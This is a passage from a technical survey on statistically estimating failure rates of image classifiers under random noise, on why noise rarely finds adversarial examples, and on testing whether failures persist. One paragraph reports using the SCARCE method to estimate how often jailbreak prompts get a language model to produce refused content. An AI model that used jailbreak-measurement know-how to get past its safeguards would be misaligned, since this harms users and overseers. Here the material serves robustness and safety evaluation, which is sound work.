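The division keeps the noise from growing over time. The correlation between Z and Z′ is 1/√(1 + s²), which is about 0.98 for s = 0.2. After 50 moves, the correlation with the starting point is still about 0.38, even if the procedure accepts every move. Rejected moves raise it further, since the variant stays where it was. Larger steps reduce the correlation, but more of them fall below the level.

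Dependence matters just as much when a tester wanders around an image and counts failures along the way. Suppose the correlation between the outcomes of two steps is r for neighbours, r² for steps two apart, and so on. N steps are then worth about

N_eff = N (1 − r)/(1 + r)

independent draws. For r = 0.98, 10,000 steps are worth about 100 draws. If none of the steps fail, the rule of three doesn't justify an upper bound of 0.03%. The right figure is closer to 3%, and even that is optimistic if the walk hasn't had time to reach some part of the ball.

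*Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies the same issue in fuzzing, which tests software by repeatedly mutating an input and running the program on it. The paper models the mutated inputs as a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the next state depends only on the current one. The larger the chain's inverse spectral gap, the more slowly the observed bug rate settles to its long-run value. In the example above, the inverse spectral gap would be 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50, so a tester should think in blocks of dozens of steps rather than single steps.

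In splitting, dependence between the variants tends to make the estimate too low. With 1,000 variants and a tenth surviving each round, the copies come from only 100 originals. If the copies hardly move, the next round tests only inputs close to those 100 and can easily miss changes that lead to failure.

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, tested Webb and colleagues' procedure on an MNIST image with a reference failure rate of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶. The estimates were far too low when each copy made few moves, and the procedure needed 500 moves per round to match the reference. On an ImageNet photograph where ResNet-18's reference failure rate was about 1 in 100 million, it returned zero even with generous settings.

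To fix this, they use the gradient of the score, which attacks also use, to guide the proposed moves toward failure. An acceptance rule corrects for this guidance, so the method still estimates the probability of failure under the original random noise. Gradients work badly with hard levels, so the method replaces the levels with a smooth penalty on variants that are far from failing, and gradually increases that penalty. About five to ten moves per round were then enough on the MNIST image, and the estimates varied much less between runs.

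The advantage of gradient methods depends on how rare the failure is. On a simple linear model with known failure rates, the gap between methods was small at one in a million and disappeared with enough runs. At one in a trillion, the gradient methods were clearly better even with many runs. For the neural networks, the reference rates came from a very long run of the gradient method, so they aren't an independent check. The method also needs a differentiable model, which rules out the random forest that Ibrahim and Salama tested.

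### Learning the score from examples

Splitting depends on a score that rises steadily as inputs get closer to failure. For image classifiers, the difference between the top two class scores is a natural choice, but some systems have no obvious equivalent. In SCARCE, Wang and colleagues instead use a measure learned from examples of failing and normal inputs.

An encoder network first turns each input into a short list of numbers, placing failures and normal inputs in different regions. A "ruler" then scores each new input by how close it is to the failures, for example by its distance from their centre. The rest is ordinary splitting, which keeps a tenth of the inputs each round.

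To check SCARCE, Wang and colleagues counted the failures among a million random variants of each MNIST image and treated the resulting rate as the truth. On 100 images they hadn't used to choose the rulers, the true mean failure rate was 0.403%. SCARCE's mean estimates with the five best rulers were between 0.402% and 0.403%, while a standard version of subset simulation gave 0.96%. SCARCE's average error per image was roughly 400 to 500 times smaller, but it used more runs, about 660,000 to 715,000 compared with 447,000. It still had between 20 and 37 false positives on the 100 images, compared with 70 for the standard method.

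This is good evidence of accuracy at moderate failure rates, where direct sampling is also practical. At a rate of 0.4%, about 25,000 direct samples give a relative error of 10%. The evidence is weaker for rare failures, where direct sampling requires too many samples. A million samples per image can't confirm an estimate such as 10⁻⁹. The rulers also need labelled failures to begin with.

SCARCE also has a guarantee that holds even if the tester stops early. With probability at least 1 − δ, the running estimate never exceeds 1/δ times the true probability at that level. For δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the estimate is never more than 20 times the true value. The guarantee assumes that the estimate for each level isn't too high on average. It doesn't rule out estimates that are far too low, which matter more for safety.

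Wang and colleagues then applied the method to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce content it should refuse. The best kind of ruler had a mean relative error of 2.6%, although the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%. A ruler carried over from the MNIST experiment had an error of 56.6%, so a tester can't assume that a ruler that works well for one system will work for another.

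### One input and a whole test set

Each of these rates is for a single input. Many published figures are instead averages over a test set, which can differ greatly from the rates for individual inputs. If 9,990 of 10,000 images have a failure rate of one in a billion and the other 10 have a rate of 50%, the average is 0.05%, or one failure in 2,000 variants, even though no image has a rate close to that.

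A tester who draws one variant per image will see about five failures and can't tell this situation from one where every image fails on one in 2,000 variants. Drawing 200 variants of each image lets the tester tell them apart. In the first case, ten images fail about 100 times each and the rest practically never fail. In the second, roughly 950 images fail at least once, and hardly any fail more than twice.

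Tit and colleagues (2023) point out that a few inputs with poor robustness usually account for most of the average failure rate. Direct sampling can therefore estimate the average easily, even when the rates for most individual inputs are far too small to measure that way.

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, measure a network's average error over a whole data set. They add Gaussian noise to the data many times and find a value that the mean squared error stays below in 95% of the trials. They scale the noise to the spread of each numeric feature and leave categories such as gender unchanged. The method takes little computation and needs no access to the network's internals. But a network with small errors everywhere can get the same value as one with large errors on a few inputs, so it is worth reporting the worst failure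 rates for individual inputs alongside the average.

Pooling the counts can also make a result look more certain than it is. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 variants of each of 100 images, and one image fails every time while the others never fail. The pooled failure rate is 1,000 out of 100,000, with a Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.94% to 1.06%. That interval assumes 100,000 independent draws, but only the 100 images were independent. One weak image in 100 gives an interval from 0.03% to 5.4% for the share of weak images in general. Drawing more variants per image won't narrow this interval, so the tester needs more images.

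### What standards and law require

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, publish a series on this subject under the number 24029. The first part, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), gives an overview of existing methods. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. The second part, from 2023, covers formal methods, and a third part on statistical methods was still in preparation in 2025.

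Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The article separately requires them to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour, and it names adversarial examples as one such threat. An estimated failure rate with a stated perturbation distribution and a confidence interval is relevant to the first duty, but it doesn't satisfy the second on its own.

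The article sets no maximum failure rate, sample size or confidence level, but it asks the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The article's duties don't apply yet because an amending law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

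## Why random noise rarely finds adversarial examples

A classifier can correctly label millions of noisy copies of a photograph and still mislabel a copy that an attacker has altered far less. The main reason is that, in a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all of a random change points in directions that don't affect the label.

### A flat boundary

Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat, like a wall, and let D be the shortest distance to it. Noise moves the image in n directions at once, but only the part that points straight at the wall brings the image closer to it. For Gaussian noise, this part is a single random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The classifier fails when that number exceeds D, so the failure rate is μ = Φ(−D/σ), where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. Solving for the distance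 gives

D = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses this formula to predict the distance from an image to the nearest error. Suppose that Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors in 1% of noisy copies of an image. One percent of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so the formula puts the boundary about 2.33 × 0.1 = 0.23 from the image. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528 values, so a typical noise vector has length 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39. The classifier is therefore correct on 99% of copies with random changes of about that length, yet a change about 170 times shorter reaches the boundary if its direction is chosen well.

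The distance to the boundary is 0.23 in any number of dimensions, but the length of the noise grows with that number. With three input values, the noise has a typical length of 0.17, less than the distance to the boundary. On a CIFAR-10 image, its typical length is 5.5, or 24 times that distance.

If a tester shrinks the noise on the photograph to a typical length of 0.23 to match the attack, σ falls to 0.0006 and the boundary is 388 standard deviations away. A random change then has about a 1 in 10³²⁶⁹⁰ chance of crossing it.

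Larger noise is more informative, but the returns diminish quickly. If a tester sees no failures in 3 million copies with σ = 0.1, the failure rate is probably below one in a million. If it is, a flat boundary must be at least 0.48 away. Lowering the failure rate from 1% to one in a million, a factor of 10,000, only doubles the distance. Randomized smoothing uses a similar formula to get a guarantee without assuming a flat boundary.

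None of this is specific to neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that linear classifiers also have adversarial examples, which many people had interpreted as a flaw of deep networks.

### How the gap grows with dimension

Fawzi and colleagues compare the length of the shortest change that alters the label with the distance one has to go in a random direction before the label changes. In n dimensions, a random direction typically has only about 1/√n of its length along the direction of the shortest change, so the second distance is about √n times the first. For the photograph, that is a factor of 388. This result is known as √d scaling because Fawzi and colleagues use d for the number of dimensions.

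Fawzi and colleagues also consider changes that are only partly random. An attacker is given m random directions in the n-dimensional input space and finds the shortest harmful change that combines them. This change is about √(n/m) times as long as the shortest harmful change in any direction. If m is 1% of n, it is only ten times as long, and may still be invisible. To demonstrate this, they built a change entirely out of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", scattered over a photograph at different sizes. The result looked the same as the original, but the network labelled it "pineapple".

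Real decision boundaries curve, and the theorem covers them only if they curve gently. This means that the largest ball that fits on one side of the boundary and touches it at a given point must have a large radius compared with the distance from the image to the boundary. When m is 1% of n, the radius must be at least about 500 times that distance. For a single random direction on the photograph, it must be more than 750,000 times that distance.

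Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula with three networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each combination. The average distance was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction for every m down to 1% of n. The agreement is very good for changes that are mostly random, but they did not test anything close to a single random direction, where the theory needs a much flatter boundary. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi (2018) derived matching results for ordinary noise and found that they accurately predicted how image networks behaved.

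### From errors in noise to adversarial examples

Ford and colleagues argue that the closeness of adversarial examples to ordinary images shouldn't have surprised people, given how often networks fail in noise. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. If the decision boundary were flat, that error would be 2.33σ away. Most images came close to this distance on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

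For instance, an ImageNet network labeled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" when the noise had σ = 0.08. The formula predicts a "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack aimed at any wrong label found a much closer error, "indri" (a kind of lemur), at 0.024.

The formula that predicts the distance to the nearest error from the failure rate in noise doesn't always hold. A CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks had its nearest errors farther away than the formula predicted. An MNIST network trained the same way became more robust to small changes chosen to fool it but did no better in noise. A tester who knows only the failure rate in noise can therefore misjudge the distance to the nearest error, especially for a network with unusual training.

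Noise can still expose a bad defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences for ImageNet networks, including JPEG compression and random resizing, which other researchers had already shown to be ineffective. These defences blocked the gradients that attacks rely on but did not remove the errors. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a simple noise test would have raised suspicions earlier.

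Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, give a reason to distinguish adversarial errors from ordinary test errors. They used an artificial image task with a known true boundary between the classes, and approximated training on unlimited data. Errors on ordinary test images were mostly near the true boundary, where people also have difficulty. Adversarial examples occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Restricting the attack to images that the task could produce eliminated 90% of the adversarial errors.

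The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Ford and colleagues' argument starts from errors on noisy images, which ordinary test sets don't contain. Both results suggest that low error on clean test images is poor evidence of how a classifier performs on images slightly outside the data.

### Concentration of measure

Part of Ford and colleagues' argument doesn't need a flat boundary. It relies on concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, if a set contains a reasonable share of the probability, almost all the rest is very close to it. For Gaussian noise, an exact theorem bounds the distance. If a share μ of noisy copies fail (with μ below one half), at least half of all noisy copies are within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This holds for every classifier, and a flat boundary keeps errors as far away as the bound allows.

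With σ = 0.1 and a 1% failure rate, at least half the copies are within 0.23 of an error, and by a more general form of the theorem, 99% are within 0.47. Two random copies of the photograph, by comparison, are typically about 55 apart. The median distance to an error can reach 0.5 only if the failure rate falls below 3 in 10 million. Ford and colleagues found that five real networks were already close to the theoretical limit, so this distance can increase much only if the networks make fewer errors in noise.

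The theorem covers noisy copies of an image, so the clean image could still be farther from any error. Extending the argument to clean images requires knowing how they are distributed. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) did this for artificial data on concentric spheres. They proved a limit on the average distance to the nearest error that depends on the error rate and not on the type of classifier. The networks they trained came close to this limit.

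Real images may not fit these theories. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, explain that most of the proofs assume each class is spread fairly smoothly over the space. A robust classifier may be possible if each class is instead confined to a tiny region far enough from the others. They shrank high-resolution photographs to a series of smaller sizes to vary the number of dimensions while keeping the content the same. The classes became more confined as resolution increased, contrary to the assumption.

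Attacks still became easier at higher resolution, and the extra difficulty of forcing one particular wrong label shrank. This matched the prediction, even though the proof did not hold in this setting. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

### A classifier that is accurate, stable and easy to attack

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, built a simple model in which high accuracy, resistance to random noise and vulnerability to attack all occur together. They begin with one image at distance ε from a flat boundary and random changes drawn uniformly from an ℓ2 ball of radius δ. The probability that a change alters the label is at most

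½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

For a CIFAR-10 image and random changes ten times as long as the shortest harmful one, this is about 1 in 10 million.

The full model has two classes, each inside a ball of radius 1, with a density that is nowhere more than a fixed multiple of the uniform density. The centres of the balls are slightly apart, and the classifier separates the classes with a flat boundary halfway between them. With uniform classes, centres 0.1 apart and 150,528 dimensions, the classifier is almost always right. In so many dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is very close to any flat slice through its centre, including the slice parallel to the boundary. That slice is 0.05 from the boundary, so almost every point is about 0.05 from the boundary, on the correct side.

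The classifier is almost never wrong, but a deliberately chosen change of length 0.1 makes it misclassify almost every input. A random change of length 2.5 causes an error at most about once in 4.7 million tries.

Sutton and colleagues extend these results to moderately curved boundaries and more general data. However, the probabilities fall with dimension only if the total length of the noise stays fixed. If the noise per pixel stays fixed instead, the total length grows as √n and cancels the effect. So if a tester uses the same σ on larger and larger images, the increase in dimension alone won't make the failure rate vanish.

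The gap between the classes also matters. In a variant of the model with no gap, the classes are two half-balls that meet along their flat faces. Random changes then move inputs across the boundary at a rate that stays above a fixed value in any number of dimensions, so a random test would reveal the problem. With a gap, ordinary inputs are too far from the boundary for random noise to move them across it, so a random test finds nothing.

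### Two thousand random changes per image

To see whether real networks behave like this, Sutton and colleagues trained small networks to distinguish pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and a set of German traffic signs. They also tested two ready-made ImageNet networks. For each correctly classified image, they moved in a straight line along the gradient of the loss and recorded the shortest change that altered the network's label. If they found one, they drew 2,000 random changes from a ball with a radius of 2, 5 or 10 times that length and checked whether any fooled the network.

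| Test images | Attack success rate | Fooled by any of 2,000 random changes, 2× length | 5× length | 10× length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pairs | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion MNIST pairs | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic sign pairs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

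The random columns show shares of the images on which the attack succeeded, and the figures for pairs are medians. An image counts if even one of 2,000 random changes causes a failure, so the failure rates for individual changes are far lower. Random noise five times as long as the attack still caused no failure on most of the vulnerable images in every dataset.

The 40.6% for CIFAR-10 is much higher than a flat boundary would produce. If each random change had a 1 in 10 million chance of crossing the boundary, 2,000 tries would succeed on at most one image in 5,000. The figure is probably so high because the attack searched in only one direction and so overestimated the distance to the nearest error. If the nearest error is half as far away as the attack estimated, about 3 in 1,000 random changes will cross a flat boundary, and at least one of 2,000 tries will almost certainly succeed.

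In one example, an attack needed a change of length 1.94 to fool a network on a picture of a cat, and 83 of 2,000 random changes of length 19.4 also fooled it. Under the flat-boundary formula, that failure rate implies an error at a distance of about 0.61, less than a third of the distance the attack found. The failure rate in random noise can therefore help show when a weak attack has missed closer errors.

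### Thin pockets or broad regions

Geometry may explain why random noise misses adversarial examples, but it does not establish what kind of mistake they are. An early suggestion was that they lie in regions where data almost never occurs. If those regions were small pockets, the decision boundary around them would have to curve sharply.

Ford and colleagues looked for isolated pockets of errors by taking flat slices through the input space, each containing a clean image, an error found with random noise and an error found with PGD. In the slices they highlight, the two errors were in the same connected region, and its edge was nearly straight. Fawzi and colleagues also found little curvature in their slices, except where the boundaries of different classes meet. But a slice covers only two of thousands of dimensions, and other slices by Ford and colleagues were more complicated.

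The shape of the boundary affects whether failures persist. If an image is just across a flat boundary, slightly more than half of its noisy copies fail, and the share increases as the image moves farther across. Image A's local failure rate of 1.5% is impossible with a flat boundary, so A must be in a thin or sharply curved region. Measuring how often adversarial examples survive noise therefore also tests whether the boundary is flat.

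Salvatore and colleagues propose that adversarial examples exist because the set of images a network accepts as a cat, for example, is so large. They started from images of random noise and adjusted the pixels until a CIFAR-10 network was more than 90% confident in a given class. They estimated that the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 independent directions, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs of one class. If the set of images accepted as cats extends in nearly every direction, any picture of a dog is likely to be close to it.

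They tested this on 18 networks and found that those with lower-dimensional classes were more robust to attacks. This is a correlation, so training that makes a network robust may lower the dimension as a side effect. Their simplified calculation, which treats the accepted set as an ellipsoid, also explains only part of the effect. Going from low to full dimension reduces the squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid from about 500 to about 50. The remaining distance is about 7, the square root of 50, while an attack within the usual CIFAR-10 limit moves an image by at most 1.74.

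### Predictive patterns and transfer

Salvatore and colleagues also mention an explanation from Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who argue that adversarial examples exploit patterns that predict the label but that people don't use. For example, a faint texture might be more common in photographs of cats than of dogs. A network trained only for accuracy is likely to learn this pattern, and an attacker can add the texture to a photograph of a dog without changing what a person sees.

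Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered training images so that a network assigned them to a different class, then relabeled them with that class. The new labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these images still did far better than chance on unaltered test images, so the small changes must have contained information that also applies to real photographs. This doesn't show that every adversarial example works this way, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are all meaningless glitches.

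Transfer is further evidence against that idea. An adversarial example transfers if it was made for one network and also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that many did, even when the second network had a different design or different training images. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network with examples computed on a separately trained copy, the original network's accuracy fell about 60% as much as it did under direct attack.

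Transfer on this scale means that the networks share weaknesses, presumably because they learned from similar data or have similar designs. If adversarial examples came from accidents in each network's training, the directions in which two networks are weak would be unrelated. Two unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a change designed for one network would typically have about 2% of its length in the direction that harms the other, and would do little more than random noise.

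This fits well with the predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe, but it doesn't prove them right. Errors could also transfer between two networks with nearly flat boundaries if similar training data tilted the boundaries the same way.

An input that causes a brittle failure in one network may still fool others, so a tester has to try it on other networks before dismissing the failure as a quirk of the first.

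## Testing whether a failure persists

Images A and B were easy to classify, but a tester needs a statistical rule to classify an image with a count such as 104 failures in 200 variants, or one the tester picked out of thousands because it failed so often.

### A decision procedure

There doesn't seem to be a standard published protocol for deciding whether a failure persists. The procedure below combines ordinary statistical steps.

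1. Before testing, fix the perturbation distribution, the threshold, the number of variants and the confidence level.
2. Check that the classifier mislabels the input and that the correct label is still the original one.
3. Draw new, independent variants of the failing input itself, not of the clean image it came from.
4. Run the classifier on the variants and count the wrong labels.
5. Compute a confidence interval for the local failure rate, for example with the Clopper-Pearson method. The failure is persistent if the whole interval is above the threshold, brittle if the whole interval is below it, and undecided if the interval contains it.

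With a threshold of one half and a confidence level of 95%, if 14 of 20 variants fail, the estimated failure rate is 70%, but the interval runs from 46% to 88%, so the failure is undecided. An input with a true rate of one half would produce 14 or more failures about 6% of the time. If 140 of 200 variants fail, the estimate is still 70%, but the interval runs from 63% to 76%, so the failure is persistent. A true rate of one half would produce 140 or more failures less than once in 100 million tests. If 104 of 200 variants fail, the interval runs from 45% to 59%, so the failure is undecided.

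The closer the true rate is to the threshold, the more variants are needed. About 50 variants give an 80% chance of reaching a verdict if the true rate is 70%, but about 5,000 are needed if it is 52%. Such a close case may not be worth resolving, since it hardly matters whether a failure recurs in 49% or 51% of variants.

As with the rule of three, the tester has to plan any extra variants in advance. For example, the tester can plan two batches and use a 97.5% interval after each, which keeps the total chance of error to at most 5%.

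The closest published method is PROVERO, which *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) introduced to decide whether a failure rate is below a threshold θ. PROVERO starts by comparing rates that are far apart, because these comparisons need few samples. With θ = 10%, it might first check whether the failure rate is below 3% or above 6%, and then whether it is below 15% or above 25%. If the first check finds a rate below 3%, the answer is yes, and if the second finds a rate above 25%, the answer is no. Otherwise, PROVERO tries again with rates closer to the threshold. It divides the permitted chance of error among all the comparisons it might make. The user also sets a tolerance η, and if the true rate lies between θ and θ + η, either answer is possible.

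With θ = 10%, a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points and a 1% chance of error, estimating the rate would take over 55 million samples. If the true rate is 30%, PROVERO needs only 4,246, but an exact interval from 100 variants would nearly always settle that case too. PROVERO is more useful when the tester doesn't know how close the rate is to the threshold, though for very close rates it needs about as many samples as plain estimation. Baluta and colleagues used it on variants of clean images, but it only requires independent samples, so it would also work on variants of a failing image.

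### Failures found by searching

Testers usually find failing inputs by searching, which can bias the test. Suppose a tester has 1,000 failing images, each with a true failure rate of one half. The tester tries 20 variants of each and picks the image with the most failures. There is a 72% chance that at least one image fails 17 times or more. Seventeen failures in 20 give a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 97% for the failure rate, so the tester would call that image persistent, although its true failure rate is the same as that of the other 999.

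Testing 200 new variants of the chosen image corrects the bias, because only about 100 of them will fail. An attack that adds random noise during its search creates the same bias, since it tends to select images that happened to fail under the noise it drew. Choosing the noise level or the threshold after seeing the counts also biases the result.

A tester who wants a verdict on all 1,000 images needs a stricter threshold as well as new variants. Each image with a true rate of one half has up to a 2.5% chance of producing an interval entirely above one half, so the tester could wrongly call about 25 images persistent. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed chance of error by the number of images. With 200 variants per image, this raises the count needed for a persistent verdict from 115 to about 130.

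The correction keeps the chance of even one wrong verdict below 5%, which is stricter than an engineer needs for a repair list. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false entries on the list. It misses fewer persistent failures but lets a few brittle ones onto the list.

### Any wrong label or the same wrong label

A tester can count every variant that gets a wrong label, or only those that get the same wrong label as the failing input. Suppose a classifier labels a handwritten 4 as "9", and of 200 variants, 90 get "9", 80 get "7" and 30 get "4". Counting any wrong label gives a rate of 85%, so the failure is persistent at a threshold of one half. Counting only "9" gives 45%, with an interval from 38% to 52%, which contains the threshold, so the result is undecided.

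After a random change to the input, a tester can count any wrong label as a persisting failure, or only the same wrong label as before. An engineer usually cares about any wrong label, but an attacker who needs the classifier to read a digit on a cheque as "9" cares only about that label. The two counts are the same if there are just two classes, such as malicious and harmless. Most published measurements of persistence count only the same wrong label, and the tester doesn't need to know the correct label to do this.

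### How much noise a label survives

A verdict at one noise level doesn't show how much more noise the failure would survive. Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, instead fix the share of noisy copies that must keep the label and measure how large the noise can get. They call an input x (γ, σ)-stable if

P( f(X′) = f(x) ) ≥ γ

where X′ is x plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Here f(x) is whatever label the classifier gives x, right or wrong, so the definition covers clean images and adversarial examples alike. The γ-persistence of x is the largest σ* such that x is (γ, σ)-stable for every σ below σ*. (The paper's conclusion has "smallest" where the formal definition has the maximum, which looks like a slip.)

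Zhao proposes a stricter measure for use in training, the radius of the largest ball around an adversarial example in which the classifier fails on every input. A single exception limits that radius, and sampling cannot rule out exceptions. Bell and colleagues mostly use γ = 0.7, so rare exceptions hardly affect their result. They call this value arbitrary and report similar results for nearby values.

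To estimate γ-persistence, they use bisection.

1. Start with a low noise level of 0.5 and a high one of 1.5. Halve the low level until at least a share γ of noisy copies keep the label, and double the high level until no more than a share γ do.
2. Estimate the share at the midpoint of the two levels.
3. If the share is within a set tolerance of γ, return the midpoint. If it is larger than γ, make the midpoint the new low level, and otherwise make it the new high level.
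4. Repeat from step 2, up to a maximum number of rounds.

Suppose γ is 0.7, the tolerance is 0.02 and the starting levels need no adjustment. At σ = 1, 62% of copies keep the label, so the noise is too large. At σ = 0.75, 78% keep it, so the noise can be larger. At σ = 0.875, 71% keep it, which is within the tolerance, so the algorithm returns 0.875. With 1,000 copies per level, the estimated share has a typical error of 1.4 percentage points, so a much smaller tolerance would be pointless.

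Bisection works well if the share falls steadily as the noise grows. If the share drops below 70% at σ = 0.2 but rises back above it before 0.5, the algorithm never tests 0.2 and returns a value too high under the formal definition. To check for such dips, a tester can first measure the share at many evenly spaced noise levels, as Bell and colleagues did at 100 levels for some of their images.

### Clean and adversarial images compared

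Bell and colleagues measured 0.7-persistence on two ImageNet networks that were already old in 2024. They altered photographs of goldfinches to make the networks assign other, randomly chosen labels. On VGG-16, from 2014, the average persistence was 0.0146 for the clean photographs and 0.0011 for the adversarial ones, a factor of 13. On AlexNet it was 0.0155 and 0.0049, a factor of about 3. The gap is large, but it was measured on only one species of bird and is weak evidence of how big the gap would be on current models.

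The MNIST experiments compared networks of different sizes, some with extra regularization, a penalty that keeps the weights small during training. The attack, which Szegedy and colleagues had used, looks for the smallest harmful change.

| Network | Test accuracy | Typical change per pixel | 0.7-persistence, clean | 0.7-persistence, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, strong regularization | 86.9% | 0.278 | 1.92 | 12.22 |
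| One layer, medium regularization | 90.8% | 0.178 | 1.37 | 4.25 |
| One layer, weak regularization | 92.1% | 0.123 | 0.93 | 1.68 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 97.6% | 0.087 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Convolutional, 32 channels | 99.0% | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.084 |
| Convolutional, 512 channels | 99.2% | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.093 |

In the three small networks, however, adversarial images are more persistent than clean ones. Bell and colleagues explain that the attack had to change these images so much that they were often more stable than an ordinary digit. A typical change of 0.278 per pixel is more than a quarter of the range from black to white, so some of the images may no longer show the original digit. Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, puts "adversaries" in quotation marks when describing how stable strong regularization makes them. Noise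 with a standard deviation of 12 would make any digit unrecognizable, so the value of 12.22 probably reflects the label the network gives to pure noise.

Low persistence alone doesn't prove that adversarial examples lie in thin regions. If an image is a distance D past a flat boundary, the share of noisy copies that keep its label is Φ(D/σ), so its 0.7-persistence is about 1.9D. An attack that looks for the smallest change will stop just across the boundary, so the image it produces will have low persistence whatever the boundary's shape.

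A share below one half is better evidence, because a flat boundary can't produce one. Bell and colleagues saw this in a photograph of a goldfinch that they had altered until VGG-16 labelled it "indigo bunting", another bird. As they added noise, "goldfinch" soon overtook "indigo bunting" and led for a short range of noise levels before other classes took over. In some of their other examples, the correct label never led.

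Noisy copies of an adversarial image often get a label that is neither the correct one nor the one the attacker wanted. Such a failure is brittle if the tester counts only the original wrong label, but it may be persistent if the tester counts any wrong label. In that case, a vote over noisy copies would return a different wrong label.

### Noise that leans towards the attack

Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, starts from the clean image instead of the failing one. He measures how closely a random change must resemble an adversarial change before it causes errors too. Let v be the direction of the adversarial change, scaled to length 1, and let r be the size of the change. The tester draws a vector z of n independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation 1, adds κ times v, and rescales the sum to size r:

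η = r · (κv + z) / ‖κv + z‖

The directional perturbation risk is the probability that the classifier mislabels x + η, the input with noise added. When κ is zero, the attack does not affect the noise's direction. As κ grows, the noise becomes more like the attack.

Under an ℓ2 limit, about κ/√(n + κ²) of the change's length lies along the attack direction v. Rossolini uses κ = n^(1/4), which he presents as a convenient reference point rather than an optimal choice. For a photograph with n = 150,528 values, κ is about 20, so roughly 5% of the change's length lies along v, about twenty times as much as in a typical uniform random change.

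He tested several attacks on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, with 256 random changes per photograph. The results below are for ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

| Attack | Attack success rate | Mean risk at the reference κ | κ at which the mean risk reaches 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 0.031 | 165 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 100% | 0.036 | 135 |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 0.118 | 37 |
| FGSM | 90.9% | 0.144 | 33 |
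| Directional noisy attack | 99.5% | 0.178 | 26 |

MI-FGSM takes several FGSM steps and carries over part of each earlier step. Rossolini's own directional noisy attack averages the gradient over random changes biased towards the current attack direction.

Twenty-step PGD fooled the network on every photograph, but random changes biased slightly toward its direction caused errors only 3% of the time. FGSM fooled the network less often, yet random changes biased toward its directions caused errors more than four times as often. PGD's extra steps apparently let it find narrow failing regions that FGSM's single large step would miss. Rossolini concludes that the attack success rate can mislead an engineer who wants to know how noise affects a network, and that a weak attack such as FGSM may be more informative.

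Part of the gap between success rate and risk comes from how the ℓ∞ noise is scaled. Its largest pixel change matches the attack's, but on a photograph the typical pixel changes by only about a fifth of that amount, while FGSM changes every pixel by the full amount. The comparison is fairer with an ℓ2 limit of 2, where the random and adversarial changes have the same length. The mean risk there was still only 0.069 for 20-step PGD, compared with 0.200 for FGSM.

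A failure can also have a low directional risk without being brittle. At the reference κ, a random change contains only a small part of the adversarial change, whereas a noisy copy of an adversarial image contains all of it. The image could therefore keep its wrong label in nearly every slightly noisy copy and still have a directional risk close to zero.

Rossolini also compared the risk with the network's confidence in the correct label of the clean photograph. At κ = 5, most photographs with a risk near 1 had low confidence, and those with high confidence had a risk near zero. At κ = 50, many high-confidence photographs were at risk too. Confidence is known to be a poor guide to whether an attack will succeed, but it may help an engineer find the images at risk from random noise, since a low-confidence image is likely to be near the decision boundary.

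### Failures that survive retraining

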